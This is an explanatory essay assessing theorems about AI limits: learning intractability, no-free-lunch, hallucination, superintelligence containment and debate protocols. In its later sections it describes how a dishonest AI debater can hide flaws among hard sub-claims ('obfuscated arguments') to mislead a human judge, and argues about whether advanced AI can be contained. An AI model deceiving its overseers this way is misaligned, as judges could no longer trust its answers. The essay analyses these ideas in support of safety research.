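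Ingenia lacks computing time, not data. Take a yes-or-no task with one right answer in each situation, and suppose that some program of at most 1,000 bits is always right. There are about 2^1001 programs that short. By the same reasoning as for the 600 one-fact rules, 70,000 random examples are almost certain to rule out every program that is wrong more than 1 percent of the time. But checking the programs one by one could take more than 10^301 trials. An engineer with unlimited time would do this. The theorem assumes unlimited access to data but limited computation, so the extra data helps less than it seems to.

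### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

Van Rooij and colleagues prove their theorem by reduction, which means showing that a fast method for one problem would provide a fast method for another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies a way of drawing pairs (x, y), where x has n bits and y is a single bit, together with a number k and a promise that one of two things is true:

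1. Some efficient program no longer than k always predicts y correctly from x.
2. No program no longer than k, however slow, is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The task is to say which. The permitted excess over one half is tiny, about one in a million if n is 400 and c is 1/2.

Suppose somebody had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. It would solve Perfect-vs-Chance like this:

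1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the human behaviour in it. There are two possible behaviours and one is right, so guessing scores 50 percent. Set K equal to k.
2. Run the learning method many times, since each run may have only a small chance of success. If the chance is 1 in 100, then 500 runs all fail less than 1 percent of the time.
3. Test every program that comes out on fresh examples, and keep the best. A quarter of a million examples will reliably tell a program that scores 51 percent from one that scores 50, even with 500 programs to test.
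4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

When a perfect short program exists, the method's guarantee applies, so one of the runs almost certainly produces a program that beats chance. When no short program beats chance, nothing the method produces can pass the test. The procedure therefore almost always solves Perfect-vs-Chance correctly, and it runs in polynomial time. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so the fast method for AI-by-Learning cannot exist.

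The intractability of Perfect-vs-Chance comes from Hirahara's 2022 paper *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, which proves that the problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as finding a timetable without clashes. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would provide fast methods for every problem in NP. Hirahara's proof uses random choices, so the theorem needs the assumption that some problems in NP have no fast method of solution, even one that makes random choices. Nobody has proved this, but most complexity theorists believe it.

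### What the hard cases look like

Hirahara's hard cases work like a bank where only certain groups of officers may open the vault together. Each officer has a long random key. To make one example, the bank picks a secret bit and splits it into shares, one per officer, so that only a permitted group can reconstruct it. It then masks each officer's share with that officer's key. The input x is the list of masked shares, and y is the secret bit.

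A program that contains the keys of a permitted group can unmask that group's shares and predict y every time. A short program can do this if some permitted group is small, but if every permitted group is large, it can't hold enough keys and can only guess. Finding out whether a small permitted group exists is NP-hard when the rules are complicated.

These examples have little to do with how people behave. Van Rooij and colleagues acknowledge that Perfect-vs-Chance is somewhat unnatural and has no special connection to human cognition. They treat this as harmless because Perfect-vs-Chance appears only in the proof.

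The limit on program length also matters. Hirahara observes that Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous linear equations, easily finds a rule that fits the examples. The hard part is deciding whether a short program can express it. Writing the rule out in full takes about one bit for each bit of x, or n bits in all. These cases are therefore hard only when K is below roughly n, the length of a single situation, and an engineer with slightly more memory could solve all of them. Real systems have far more memory. A well-known image-recognition network from 2012 had about 60 million adjustable numbers, or roughly 2 billion bits, while each input image had about 1.2 million bits.

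Complexity theorists can repair this part of the argument. Hirahara notes that, under assumptions from cryptography, learning is hard even if the learner may output much longer programs than the one it is looking for. The theorem would then still hold, but it would depend on a stronger assumption.

### Two meanings of the same letter

The more serious problem is that D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Ingenia's task, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including the bank's masked secrets. Guerzhoy pointed this out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), less than two months after the theorem appeared. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, published his reply in 2026.

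Guerzhoy argues that neither reading of D gives the intended result. If D is arbitrary, the proof works, but it shows only that some things are too hard to learn from examples, which Leslie Valiant established in 1984. If D is human behaviour, the first step of the reduction fails. A method that learns human behaviour need not work on the bank's secrets, so nobody can use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. The appendix to the original paper requires the method to work "regardless of the distribution", but the list of Ingenia's advantages omits this requirement.

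Learning theorists routinely make such demands. Hirahara and Nanashima explain in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica* that a learner in the standard model must succeed on every function in a class and on every distribution of examples. Anyone who wants a guarantee for unknown future uses has good reason to require this. But a proof that no learner can meet this worst-case requirement leaves open whether a learner that doesn't meet it can still succeed on the one distribution that matters.

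One can also see without complexity theory that the theorem cannot be about human behaviour alone. Let A be the algorithm that, according to computationalism, produces human behaviour. One possible "learning method" ignores the examples and prints A, which is fast and succeeds on human behaviour. Nobody knows how to write this method, but its existence would refute a theorem that no fast method can learn human behaviour. The same argument applies to any single distribution with a good program, so the theorem can be true only of a collection of distributions so varied that no one fast method handles them all.

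Guerzhoy also argues that the same reasoning would prove something plainly false. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that people have sorted into categories. The proof works just as well if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", and it would then show that no machine can feasibly learn to label the photographs even slightly better than chance. But the 2012 network, choosing among a thousand categories, was right more than half the time, compared with one time in a thousand by chance.

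A defender could avoid the contradiction by pointing out that ImageNet photographs have a fixed size, whereas the theorem is about what happens as situations grow without limit. But human situations have a limited size too, so by the same reasoning the theorem doesn't rule out any particular human-like AI.

### Hard problems with easy cases

Satisfiability, or SAT, is the best-known NP-hard problem, and it shows how little we can infer from a worst-case result about problems from a particular source. A SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies them all. No known method solves every SAT problem quickly, but whole families are easy. If every condition includes at least one part of the form "x is true", making every variable true satisfies the whole list. If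 no condition has more than two parts, a simple method always finds the answer quickly. Chip designers routinely use SAT programs on lists with hundreds of thousands of variables, which works because lists from real chips have a structure the programs can use.

Now suppose a company only handles lists whose conditions have two parts. A consultant offers it a faster computer, error-free lists and any method it likes, then points out that SAT is NP-hard and concludes that the company's real problem must be even harder. The offer would help, but the consultant has also replaced the company's lists with all possible lists, which makes the problem much harder than the real one.

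Ingenia's case has the same structure. The clean data, free choice of method and low standard of success make the problem easier, but the requirement to handle every D makes it harder. However many changes make the problem easier, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that none makes it harder before calling their result a lower bound.

### One task of a fixed size

Even a proof about the right distribution would not apply directly to a machine that handles situations only up to some fixed size. Intractability describes how the number of steps grows with n, not how many steps any particular n requires. A method that takes 2^(n/1,000,000) steps is exponential, but it needs only 1,024 steps when n is 10 million. A method that takes n^100 steps is polynomial, but it is useless even when n is 10. Van Rooij and colleagues write that scaling up to "medium to large n" will take astronomical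 resources, but the theorem doesn't establish how large n has to be for that to happen.

*10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and claims that complexity theory has nothing practical to say about the limits of AI or of people, because its results mainly concern fully general solutions in the limit. This is too sweeping. Cryptographers rely on hard problems every day, but before they recommend a key length, they study how long the best known attacks take on keys of that length. Nobody has done the equivalent for learning human behaviour.

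The same confusion affects claims about errors. According to van Rooij and colleagues, however much AI improves, it will be wrong in "exponentially many situations". Even if this is true, the AI could still perform excellently. In the earlier example with 300 yes-or-no facts, a system that is right in 99 percent of situations is still wrong in about 2 × 10^88 of them.

Van Rooij and colleagues also say that every AI produced in practice must fail the theorem's low standard. This looks false at the sizes people deal with. If the behaviour is a written reply of a hundred characters, nearly all possible strings are gibberish, so the chance of hitting a human-like reply at random is practically zero. A language model that gives a plausible reply one time in a hundred beats chance by almost a percentage point. The claim might still hold as n grows without limit, but then no test of a particular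 system could confirm it. The experiments they cite, in which AI systems behaved unlike people, are evidence about the systems tested and don't support the theorem.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems rest on a similar argument, but they involve an average over all problems instead of the worst case. In their simplest form, if every possible rule is equally likely, all learners do equally well on average in situations they haven't seen.

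Suppose three yes-or-no facts describe each situation, so there are eight situations, and each has a yes-or-no answer. A learner has seen the answers to six. The other two answers could be yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no, so four rules fit what it has seen. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both answers right under one of these rules, one right under two of them, and neither right under the last. Averaged over the four rules, it gets one of the two right, the same as tossing a coin. The same proof works for any number of situations and any learner, however much computing power it has.

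The theorem is correct, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that every rule is equally likely. Almost all possible rules have no pattern and no description shorter than a complete list of their answers. If the rules we had to learn were like that, learning would be hopeless for people as well as machines. Learning is feasible in our world because the rules people care about have a lot of structure, and a learner whose inductive bias matches that structure can beat one whose bias doesn't. As Guerzhoy summarizes the theorems, no model is necessarily better than another on an arbitrary problem, but a good model exists for any particular computable function.

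Guerzhoy gives convolutional networks as an example. These networks apply the same small pattern detector at every position in an image, so what they learn about an edge in one corner carries over to the others. This bias suits photographs, and researchers believe it makes the networks easy to train on them. A proof that human behaviour is unlearnable would have to rule out every bias that might suit human behaviour in the same way. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find a good one, but he denies that anyone has proved it impossible.

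The two results fail to transfer for related reasons, but the no-free-lunch theorem limits learners that have too little data, while the Ingenia theorem limits learners that have too little time. The no-free-lunch theorem places no limit on a learner that has seen every situation. The Ingenia theorem assumes that a good short program exists, which already excludes most patternless rules. Someone who answers one theorem by pointing to the structure of the world still needs a separate answer to the other, because a rule can have a short description and still be extremely hard to find, as the bank's secrets show.

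### Where the theorem fits among sceptical arguments

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit they claim:

| Claimed limit on human-level language | An argument of this kind |
|---|---|
| No computer can produce it | Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorems about unprovable statements |
| Producing it takes too long | Jerry Fodor's argument that thought must solve the "frame problem", which is intractable in general |
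| Models cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data | Yann LeCun's argument that language models lack a model of the world |
| Models of this type cannot represent it | The comparison of language models to "stochastic parrots" that stitch phrases together |
| Producing it is not computation at all | Some indirect versions of Penrose's argument |

Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many of these arguments are about learning, even when they seem to claim something stronger. In LeCun's argument, for example, the question is whether networks can learn a model of the world from text, since large enough networks can represent one in principle. Guerzhoy puts the Ingenia theorem in the same group and values it as an exemplary case because its claim is precise enough for others to find the error. It fits the group a little awkwardly, since the shortage it describes is of computing time.

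In the same paper, Guerzhoy questions whether sceptics are entitled to assume that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures that use language. If producing them is intractable unless P = NP, he argues, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This argument has the same weakness he found in his opponents' argument. Evolution produced one species, a single case of a fixed size, which leaves a third possibility, that the general problem is intractable but this case was feasible. His example shows that a physical process can reach human-level language with finite resources, but it gives no reason to doubt that P ≠ NP.

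### How the authors restated the result

*Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by Van Rooij and Guest, repeats the claim without mentioning Guerzhoy's objection. Its preprint says the 2024 paper showed that training AI systems to reach human-level cognition is intractable, so the sun will die out before anyone creates such a system by machine learning. The published wording is milder in places. The preprint says AI systems cannot "possibly" approximate human cognition in any reliable way, while the article says they cannot "realistically" do so in a reliable and domain-general way, meaning across every kind of situation.

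The preprint's closest answer to the ImageNet example is a footnote that limits the theorem to domain-general prediction and acknowledges that AI systems may mimic people on well-defined tasks. But the proof doesn't depend on this distinction. The hard cases in Perfect-vs-Chance each require only a yes-or-no answer, which is about as narrow as a task can be. If the proof applied to human behaviour as a whole, it would apply equally to labelling photographs.

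The 2024 paper extends the result to parts of cognition. It argues that no one can build human-level cognition piece by piece, because if making the pieces and combining them were both tractable, making the whole would be too. This reasoning is valid, but it depends on the premise that making the whole is intractable.

By late 2026, AI systems could finish many programming jobs that take a skilled person a day or more, and had proved several famous open conjectures in mathematics. According to a June blog post, Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), AI and other advances in computing had already delivered most of the good consequences that P = NP would have. This progress counts heavily against the prediction that systems built in these decades would not capture even one coherent human capacity, though it does not affect the mathematics of the Ingenia theorem.

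These abilities don't prove that the systems think as people do, since a machine can match people's results while making quite different mistakes. The failure of the theorem also doesn't show that human-like AI is inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that something can be possible in principle but infeasible in practice, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved human-like AI inevitable.

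### What a repaired proof would have to show

A repaired proof would first need a mathematical description of human behaviour, or at least of some feature that makes it hard to learn. Guerzhoy regards this as a basic barrier, because nobody can prove a reduction to a problem without defining it. He rejects the reply that human behaviour is so varied as to be "almost" arbitrary. Human chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess, and photographs have a layered structure that random dots lack.

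The description would also have to cover more than one distribution, since for any single distribution a trivial method can just print the answer. A natural choice would be the set of all the ways human behaviour might turn out, given everything engineers already know about it. The more they know, the smaller this set is, and the harder it is to prove that no method handles every case in it.

Next, the proof would need a different assumption about complexity. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and a problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy on average. Complexity theorists use the name Heuristica for a world in which NP is hard in the worst case but easy on average, and in 2022 Hirahara listed ruling it out as a major open question. Hirahara and Nanashima had already shown that if NP is easy on average, fast learners exist for every efficiently computable rule, provided that a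 computer can efficiently generate the examples and the learner may write a long enough program. In Heuristica, the assumption behind the Ingenia theorem could therefore be true and such learning would still be feasible. The repaired proof would have to assume that certain problems are hard on average, as cryptographers do, and then show that human behaviour contains problems of that kind.

One way to try to prove this is to find a part of human behaviour that cannot be learned. People can carry out algorithms with unpredictable output, such as encrypting a message with a one-time pad, a secret random key as long as the message. No learner without the key can predict the result, but Guerzhoy points out that this is obvious and uninteresting. An AI that produced random-looking text in the same situation would seem just as human to anyone else without the key. Fortnow, in *How Does Machine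 Learning Manage Complexity?*, suggests that machine learning copes with complex systems in much the same way, by using probability. Guerzhoy adds that people usually run long algorithms with pen and paper, and the algorithm may be much easier to learn from data that includes these written steps. A convincing proof would have to find an unlearnable part of human behaviour that matters in its own right.

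The theorem's low standard of success makes it harder to base a proof on unlearnable parts of human behaviour. The AI only has to beat chance slightly on average, so it can fail completely on an unlearnable tenth of human behaviour and still pass easily by learning the rest. Such a proof would have to show that the unlearnable parts make up almost all of human behaviour, or raise the standard. Raising the standard would remove one of Ingenia's five advantages, and the result would leave open whether an AI could be human-like to a lower but still useful degree.

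Finally, a proof meant to apply to real projects would need to include an estimate of how many steps the best possible method takes on situations as complex as the ones people face, and a comparison of that number with the computing power engineers can expect to have.

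## Theorems that grant unlimited computation

Van Rooij and colleagues gave their engineer unlimited data but only a feasible amount of computing time. Other theorems about AI remove the limit on computation. One shows that language models with unlimited computing power still make errors. Another shows that no program can always predict whether a program with unlimited memory will do harm. A third shows that a debate between two perfect AI debaters leads to the truth. All three proofs are sound, but their implications for real systems depend largely on who or what gets the extra computation.

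### The diagonal argument about hallucination

A language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible falsehood, such as an invented date of birth. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) sets out to prove that this can never be eliminated. The paper treats a language model as any computer program that takes in a string of text and always finishes and returns another. There is no limit on how long the program may run or how many examples it may train on. A function called the ground truth defines the one correct answer to every string. Under the paper's definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one answer wrong.

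The proof uses diagonalization, a technique that Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century to compare the sizes of infinite sets. With three models and three yes-or-no questions, it works like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Ground truth | no | no | yes |

Xu and colleagues build the bottom row by going down the diagonal and changing each answer. Model 1 is therefore wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2, and so on. The same method works for an infinite list of models, provided a computer can generate the list. More training doesn't help, because each model has a separate row for every stage of its training. If answers can be any text, the correct answer to question n can instead be one that none of the first n models gives, which makes every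 model wrong about infinitely many questions.

All existing language models belong to a list of this kind. No computer can list all the programs that always finish, so for the full set Xu and colleagues prove only that each model gets some ground truth wrong, which may be a different one for each model. In both results, a computer can calculate the ground truth, so some other program gets every answer right.

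Xu and colleagues then argue that if hallucination is inevitable for their imaginary models, which are far more powerful than real ones and operate in a simpler world, it must be inevitable for real models too. The extra power is a conservative assumption, but the choice of ground truth is not, because it depends on the models' own answers. It is as if an examiner read every candidate's answers before deciding which to count as correct. Real facts don't change in response to what models say about them, so the theorem doesn't show that a model must be wrong about anyone's birthday. For any finite set of questions, some program stores all the right answers.

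The theorem does establish that no single program can be right about everything that computers can calculate. This has some practical meaning, because users can ask a model for the output of any program. For example, Xu and colleagues consider listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. When n is 100, there are about 10^30 strings, and no real model has time to write them out. But lack of time doesn't explain why a model invents a birthday, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computational abilities.

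They also claim, as a direct corollary, that nobody can leave safety-critical decisions to language models without external aids such as human control. That may be good advice, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. The proof assumes only that language models are computable, so it applies equally to the software that decides when to inflate a car's airbags.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) still makes this inference. It repeats the diagonal proof and concludes that a model will always hallucinate on some queries, however large or well trained it becomes. From the version of the proof that yields infinitely many errors, it concludes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". But infinitely many errors can still be rare. There are infinitely many multiples of a million, yet they make up only one in every million whole numbers.

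### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that, although the diagonal theorem still holds, enough correct training data can make the probability of an error as small as anyone likes, whatever the ground truth and however often users ask each question. Suppose, for example, that users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question from the twenty-first onwards makes infinitely many errors, but a user meets one only about once in a million questions.

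The proof uses a deliberately crude learner. Like the earlier program, it stores its examples in a table, but it returns a blank instead of guessing when a question isn't in the table. Very long questions are rare, so the learner can ignore those above some length. Only finitely many questions remain, so with enough examples it will have seen nearly all that users are likely to ask.

This reply also rests on a generous assumption, because the data it requires grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10^28 strings of twenty characters. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no learner can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. Knowing in advance how much data is enough also requires knowing roughly how long users' questions tend to be.

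Suzuki and colleagues use this theorem to show that the diagonal theorem sets no minimum error rate. A single learner is enough to show this, even if it is impractical. The theorem would fail the check on results that hold only in the limit if they offered it as a guarantee that real models can become reliable, but they don't. They conclude that where hallucination causes trouble, people should blame the data or the algorithm rather than an innate limit of computation. This is correct, although the missing data may be more than anyone could ever collect.

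### A bound that holds even with error-free data

A different argument does give an error rate. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, looked for the errors that remain under ideal conditions, to identify a basic cause. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They assume that the training data contains no errors and place no limit on the learner's computing power.

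"Why Language Models Hallucinate" starts from the fact that anyone can turn a model that generates text into a classifier of valid statements, by checking whether the model gives a statement more than a certain probability. If that classifier is often wrong, the model must often generate errors. No classifier can reliably judge facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from other people's birthdays.

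For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 99 percent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them that answer a question found only once in the data. There are m possible wrong answers (364 for birthdays). The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It takes the answers to which the model assigns a probability above 1/m and compares how often the model gives them with how often they appear in the training data.

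Suppose the data contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, 20 million of which concern someone mentioned only once. Then s is 0.20, the second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015. A perfectly calibrated model, with δ equal to zero, must therefore be wrong at least 18 percent of the time. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If a fifth of the statements concern people mentioned once, then about a fifth of future questions will concern people never mentioned. A model that imitates its data states birthdays for these people too, and 364 out of 365 such guesses are wrong.

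Assuming error-free data is conservative because a learner could always add errors to clean data, so errors in the data cannot improve the best achievable result. Assuming unlimited computation is also conservative, because only the learner gets it. Birthdays are fixed before training and cannot depend on the model's answers, unlike the ground truth in the diagonal argument. With only 10,000 examples, however, the formula's third term is about 0.90, and the bound establishes nothing. *Innovation* (2026), a later analysis of Kalai and Vempala's original bounds, states more generally that a calibrated model must hallucinate if the probability of encountering an unseen fact exceeds the error terms.

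The bound also allows a model to make no errors if δ is large enough. Suppose a model gives the right birthday for everyone in its data and answers "I don't know" about everyone else. It makes no errors, but it abstains on about a fifth of questions. If the training data always states a birthday, this difference makes δ about 0.20, which cancels s. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable for all language models. They describe a simple system that never hallucinates because it uses a database of answers and a calculator, and answers "I don't know" to everything else.

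Their result applies to base models, which have learned only to imitate a large body of text. This training pushes δ towards zero, because a miscalibrated model could imitate the text better by rescaling its probabilities. Developers can then train the model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so even a wild guess had a better expected score. They propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model the penalty. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, a guess with an 80 percent chance of being right loses a point on average, so the model scores better by abstaining.

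Error rates can also differ greatly between models on the same easy question. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the right answer is 1. They report that DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step before answering, counts letters reliably. The diagonal theorem applies to both models, so it cannot explain the difference.

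### Checking whether a program will do harm

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Given any supposed checker, one could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues use this result to argue that people cannot contain an AI far more intelligent than themselves. They define containment as a control program that stops the AI whenever it would harm people and lets it run otherwise. This requires a harm checker, which takes any program and its input and correctly predicts whether running it will do harm.

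The proof is a reduction:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then, if T ever stops, carries out some action that harms people.
3. Give the new program to the harm checker. It does harm exactly when T stops, so the checker's answer also settles whether T stops.

A harm checker that worked on every program would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For example, T could go through the even numbers above 2 and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The new program is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so the checker would have to settle the conjecture, along with every other question of this form.

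Both the checker and the program T that it examines have unlimited memory in this proof, but it is T's memory that makes the checker's task impossible. T can keep reaching new states for ever, so the checker may never be able to conclude that T won't stop. If T's machine instead has b bits of memory and gets no new input while it runs, it has only 2^b possible states. If T hasn't stopped after 2^b steps, it must have repeated a state, and because the same state always leads to the same next step, it will loop for ever. A checker can therefore find out whether T stops by running a copy of it for at most 2^b steps, which is 1,024 steps for ten bits. The copy and the step counter together need only about twice as much memory as T.

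So the theorem is false for finite machines, which are the only kind anyone can build. Checking them is still impractical because a machine with 300 bits could take 2 × 10^90 steps, and a phone has billions of bits. But that obstacle is the checker's running time, and a theorem about what is computable has no bearing on that.

The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out checking a program designed to be checkable. For example, a program always stops if every loop in it repeats a fixed number of times. Engineers use formal verification to prove mathematically that safety-critical software, such as software for train scheduling, behaves as intended. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that such methods work only for highly restricted programs. They argue that a superintelligence would use a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world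 as its input, since otherwise it could not help with epidemics or poverty.

The argument depends mostly on this reply, which isn't part of the proof. A program written in a general-purpose language may still be simple enough to check. Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligence could simulate any program, including one that ends by harming people. If it would carry out any program it was given, nobody could decide in general whether it would do harm. But simulating a program is different from acting on its output. A web browser runs programs written by strangers, and its designers try to protect the user's files by giving those programs no command that deletes them, so they don't have to predict when each program will stop. But browsers have security flaws, and an AI that gives advice could do harm through the advice alone.

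A checker can also avoid the theorem's limit by abstaining, much as a language model can. It can allow only the programs it has proved safe and block the rest. If its proofs are sound and its definition of harm is right, it never lets a harmful program through. The theorem then implies only that it must block some harmless programs too. Whether it would block too many to be useful is a practical question.

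Alfonseca and colleagues are also pessimistic because even tiny programs can be very hard to analyse. Busy beavers are the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. The best five-state program found wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and in 2016 nobody knew whether another could beat it, because about forty programs remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge produced a computer-checked proof that none could. The example supports the claim about tiny programs, but it also shows that people can solve particular cases of a problem that no program can solve in general.

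Some researchers who doubt that anyone can control advanced AI have noticed the theorem's limits. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, considers confinement unlikely to succeed but observes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs". Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, survey dozens of such theorems and find that some rest on implicit assumptions that limit their use. They conclude that results like this one rule out guarantees of 100 percent security. Even this conclusion is too strong for a particular program, because there may be a proof that it is safe. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee and are confident in their safety for all practical purposes. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but accept that computability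 theory cannot settle the question.

### A guarantee that needs perfect debaters

The third theorem supports a hopeful conclusion. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose training two AI systems to argue before a human judge, who rewards the one that gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so the judge can get honest answers to questions far beyond the judge's own ability.

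"AI safety via debate" models the human judge as a program that runs in polynomial time and gives the debaters unlimited computing power. Alone, the judge can settle only questions it can answer quickly. If one AI can present a solution, the judge can also settle questions whose solutions are quick to check. If a second AI can raise objections, the judge can decide whether some proposal survives every objection. Each further round adds another reply, and when the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal debaters can lead the judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

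One example is a debate over how many primes there are up to 2^100, a range of about 10^30 numbers. The first debater, Alice, states the total and the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong but her figures add up, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. The second debater, Bob, points to a half with a wrong count, and Alice divides that half in the same way. After a hundred rounds, a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge does almost no work, but Bob must know in every round which half has a wrong count.

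Both debaters receive unlimited computation, but this assumption is conservative only for the liar. An honest debater who plays perfectly beats every opponent, so making the liar stronger doesn't weaken the guarantee. But the guarantee depends on the honest debater playing perfectly, and real debaters won't. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that no practical system can achieve optimal play and that their hope for nearly optimal play is "far from a solid argument". They also warn that if one debater is much stronger than the other, the stronger one may be able to tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute.

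Their only experiment had near-perfect debaters too. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge identified 59.4 percent of digits correctly from six random pixels and 88.9 percent from six pixels revealed in a debate. But the debaters simulated 10,000 continuations before each move and had full access to the judge, which is feasible in a game of six moves but unrealistic for an argument about economics. A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), shows that the number of bits of the transcript the judge needs to examine grows only with the logarithm of the question's size. This saves human effort, but the honest debater still has to find the winning argument.

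### Obfuscated arguments

An honest debater with limited computation can lose even when both sides know that the liar is wrong. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, so both debaters know that it has factors, but the test doesn't find them. Alice divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. To refute her, Bob has to choose a range that contains one, then a smaller range within it, and so on until he reaches the factor. No published method can do this in a reasonable time for numbers as large as those used in cryptography.

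In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into hard ones and hides the flaw among them. If one claim in ten is false at each of ten levels, an opponent who can only guess finds the flaw, on average, once in ten billion debates. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that it had arisen without prompting in earlier experiments.

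*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that, under an earlier protocol, the honest side can win even with limited computing time. The major drawback is that the debaters must write out the complete argument in a form that a human could check, instead of examining only the disputed part.

### What prover-estimator debate guarantees

In the newer protocol, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, assigns probabilities to them. Alice then chooses a claim to examine further and states whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She earns a reward only if she gets the direction right, and the reward increases with the size of his error. In the final round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

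Suppose Alice makes ten claims, exactly one of them is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can give each claim a 10 percent chance of being false and still be certain that one of them is, which makes Alice's main claim false. To benefit, Alice would have to show that one of his estimates is badly wrong. Not knowing which claim is false helped her in the original debate, but here it means she will probably pick a true claim, for which Bob's estimate was off by only ten percentage points.

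Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover in this game who knows the answers to all her smaller claims is guaranteed a minimum average reward, whatever the estimator does, provided her argument is stable. They also prove, without assuming stability, that for every dishonest prover there is an estimator that keeps her average reward low while using only moderately more computation than she does. Neither debater needs unlimited computation any more.

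An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. Formally, if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning that majority would require reversing a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. A proof with ten essential steps fails if any step is wrong. If exactly one step is wrong and each is equally likely to be the one, each step has only a 10 percent chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 10. An honest prover who has only unstable arguments may lose even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol cannot distinguish true claims from false ones when the arguments are unstable.

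An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which left an error in the main theorem. Three of the paper's authors found the mistake and fixed it by using the separate probability of each claim instead.

The corrected theorem still requires a great deal. Suppose ρ is 4 and the argument has four levels below the main claim. If training comes close enough to an equilibrium, in which neither debater can gain much by changing strategy, the theorem can guarantee that the prover answers more than 95 percent of questions correctly. This guarantee requires that stability and the prover's knowledge of her smaller claims each fail on no more than about one question in 100,000. The bound on the estimator's computation also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims at each level. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. These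 figures come from a proof, and the requirements in practice may be much weaker.

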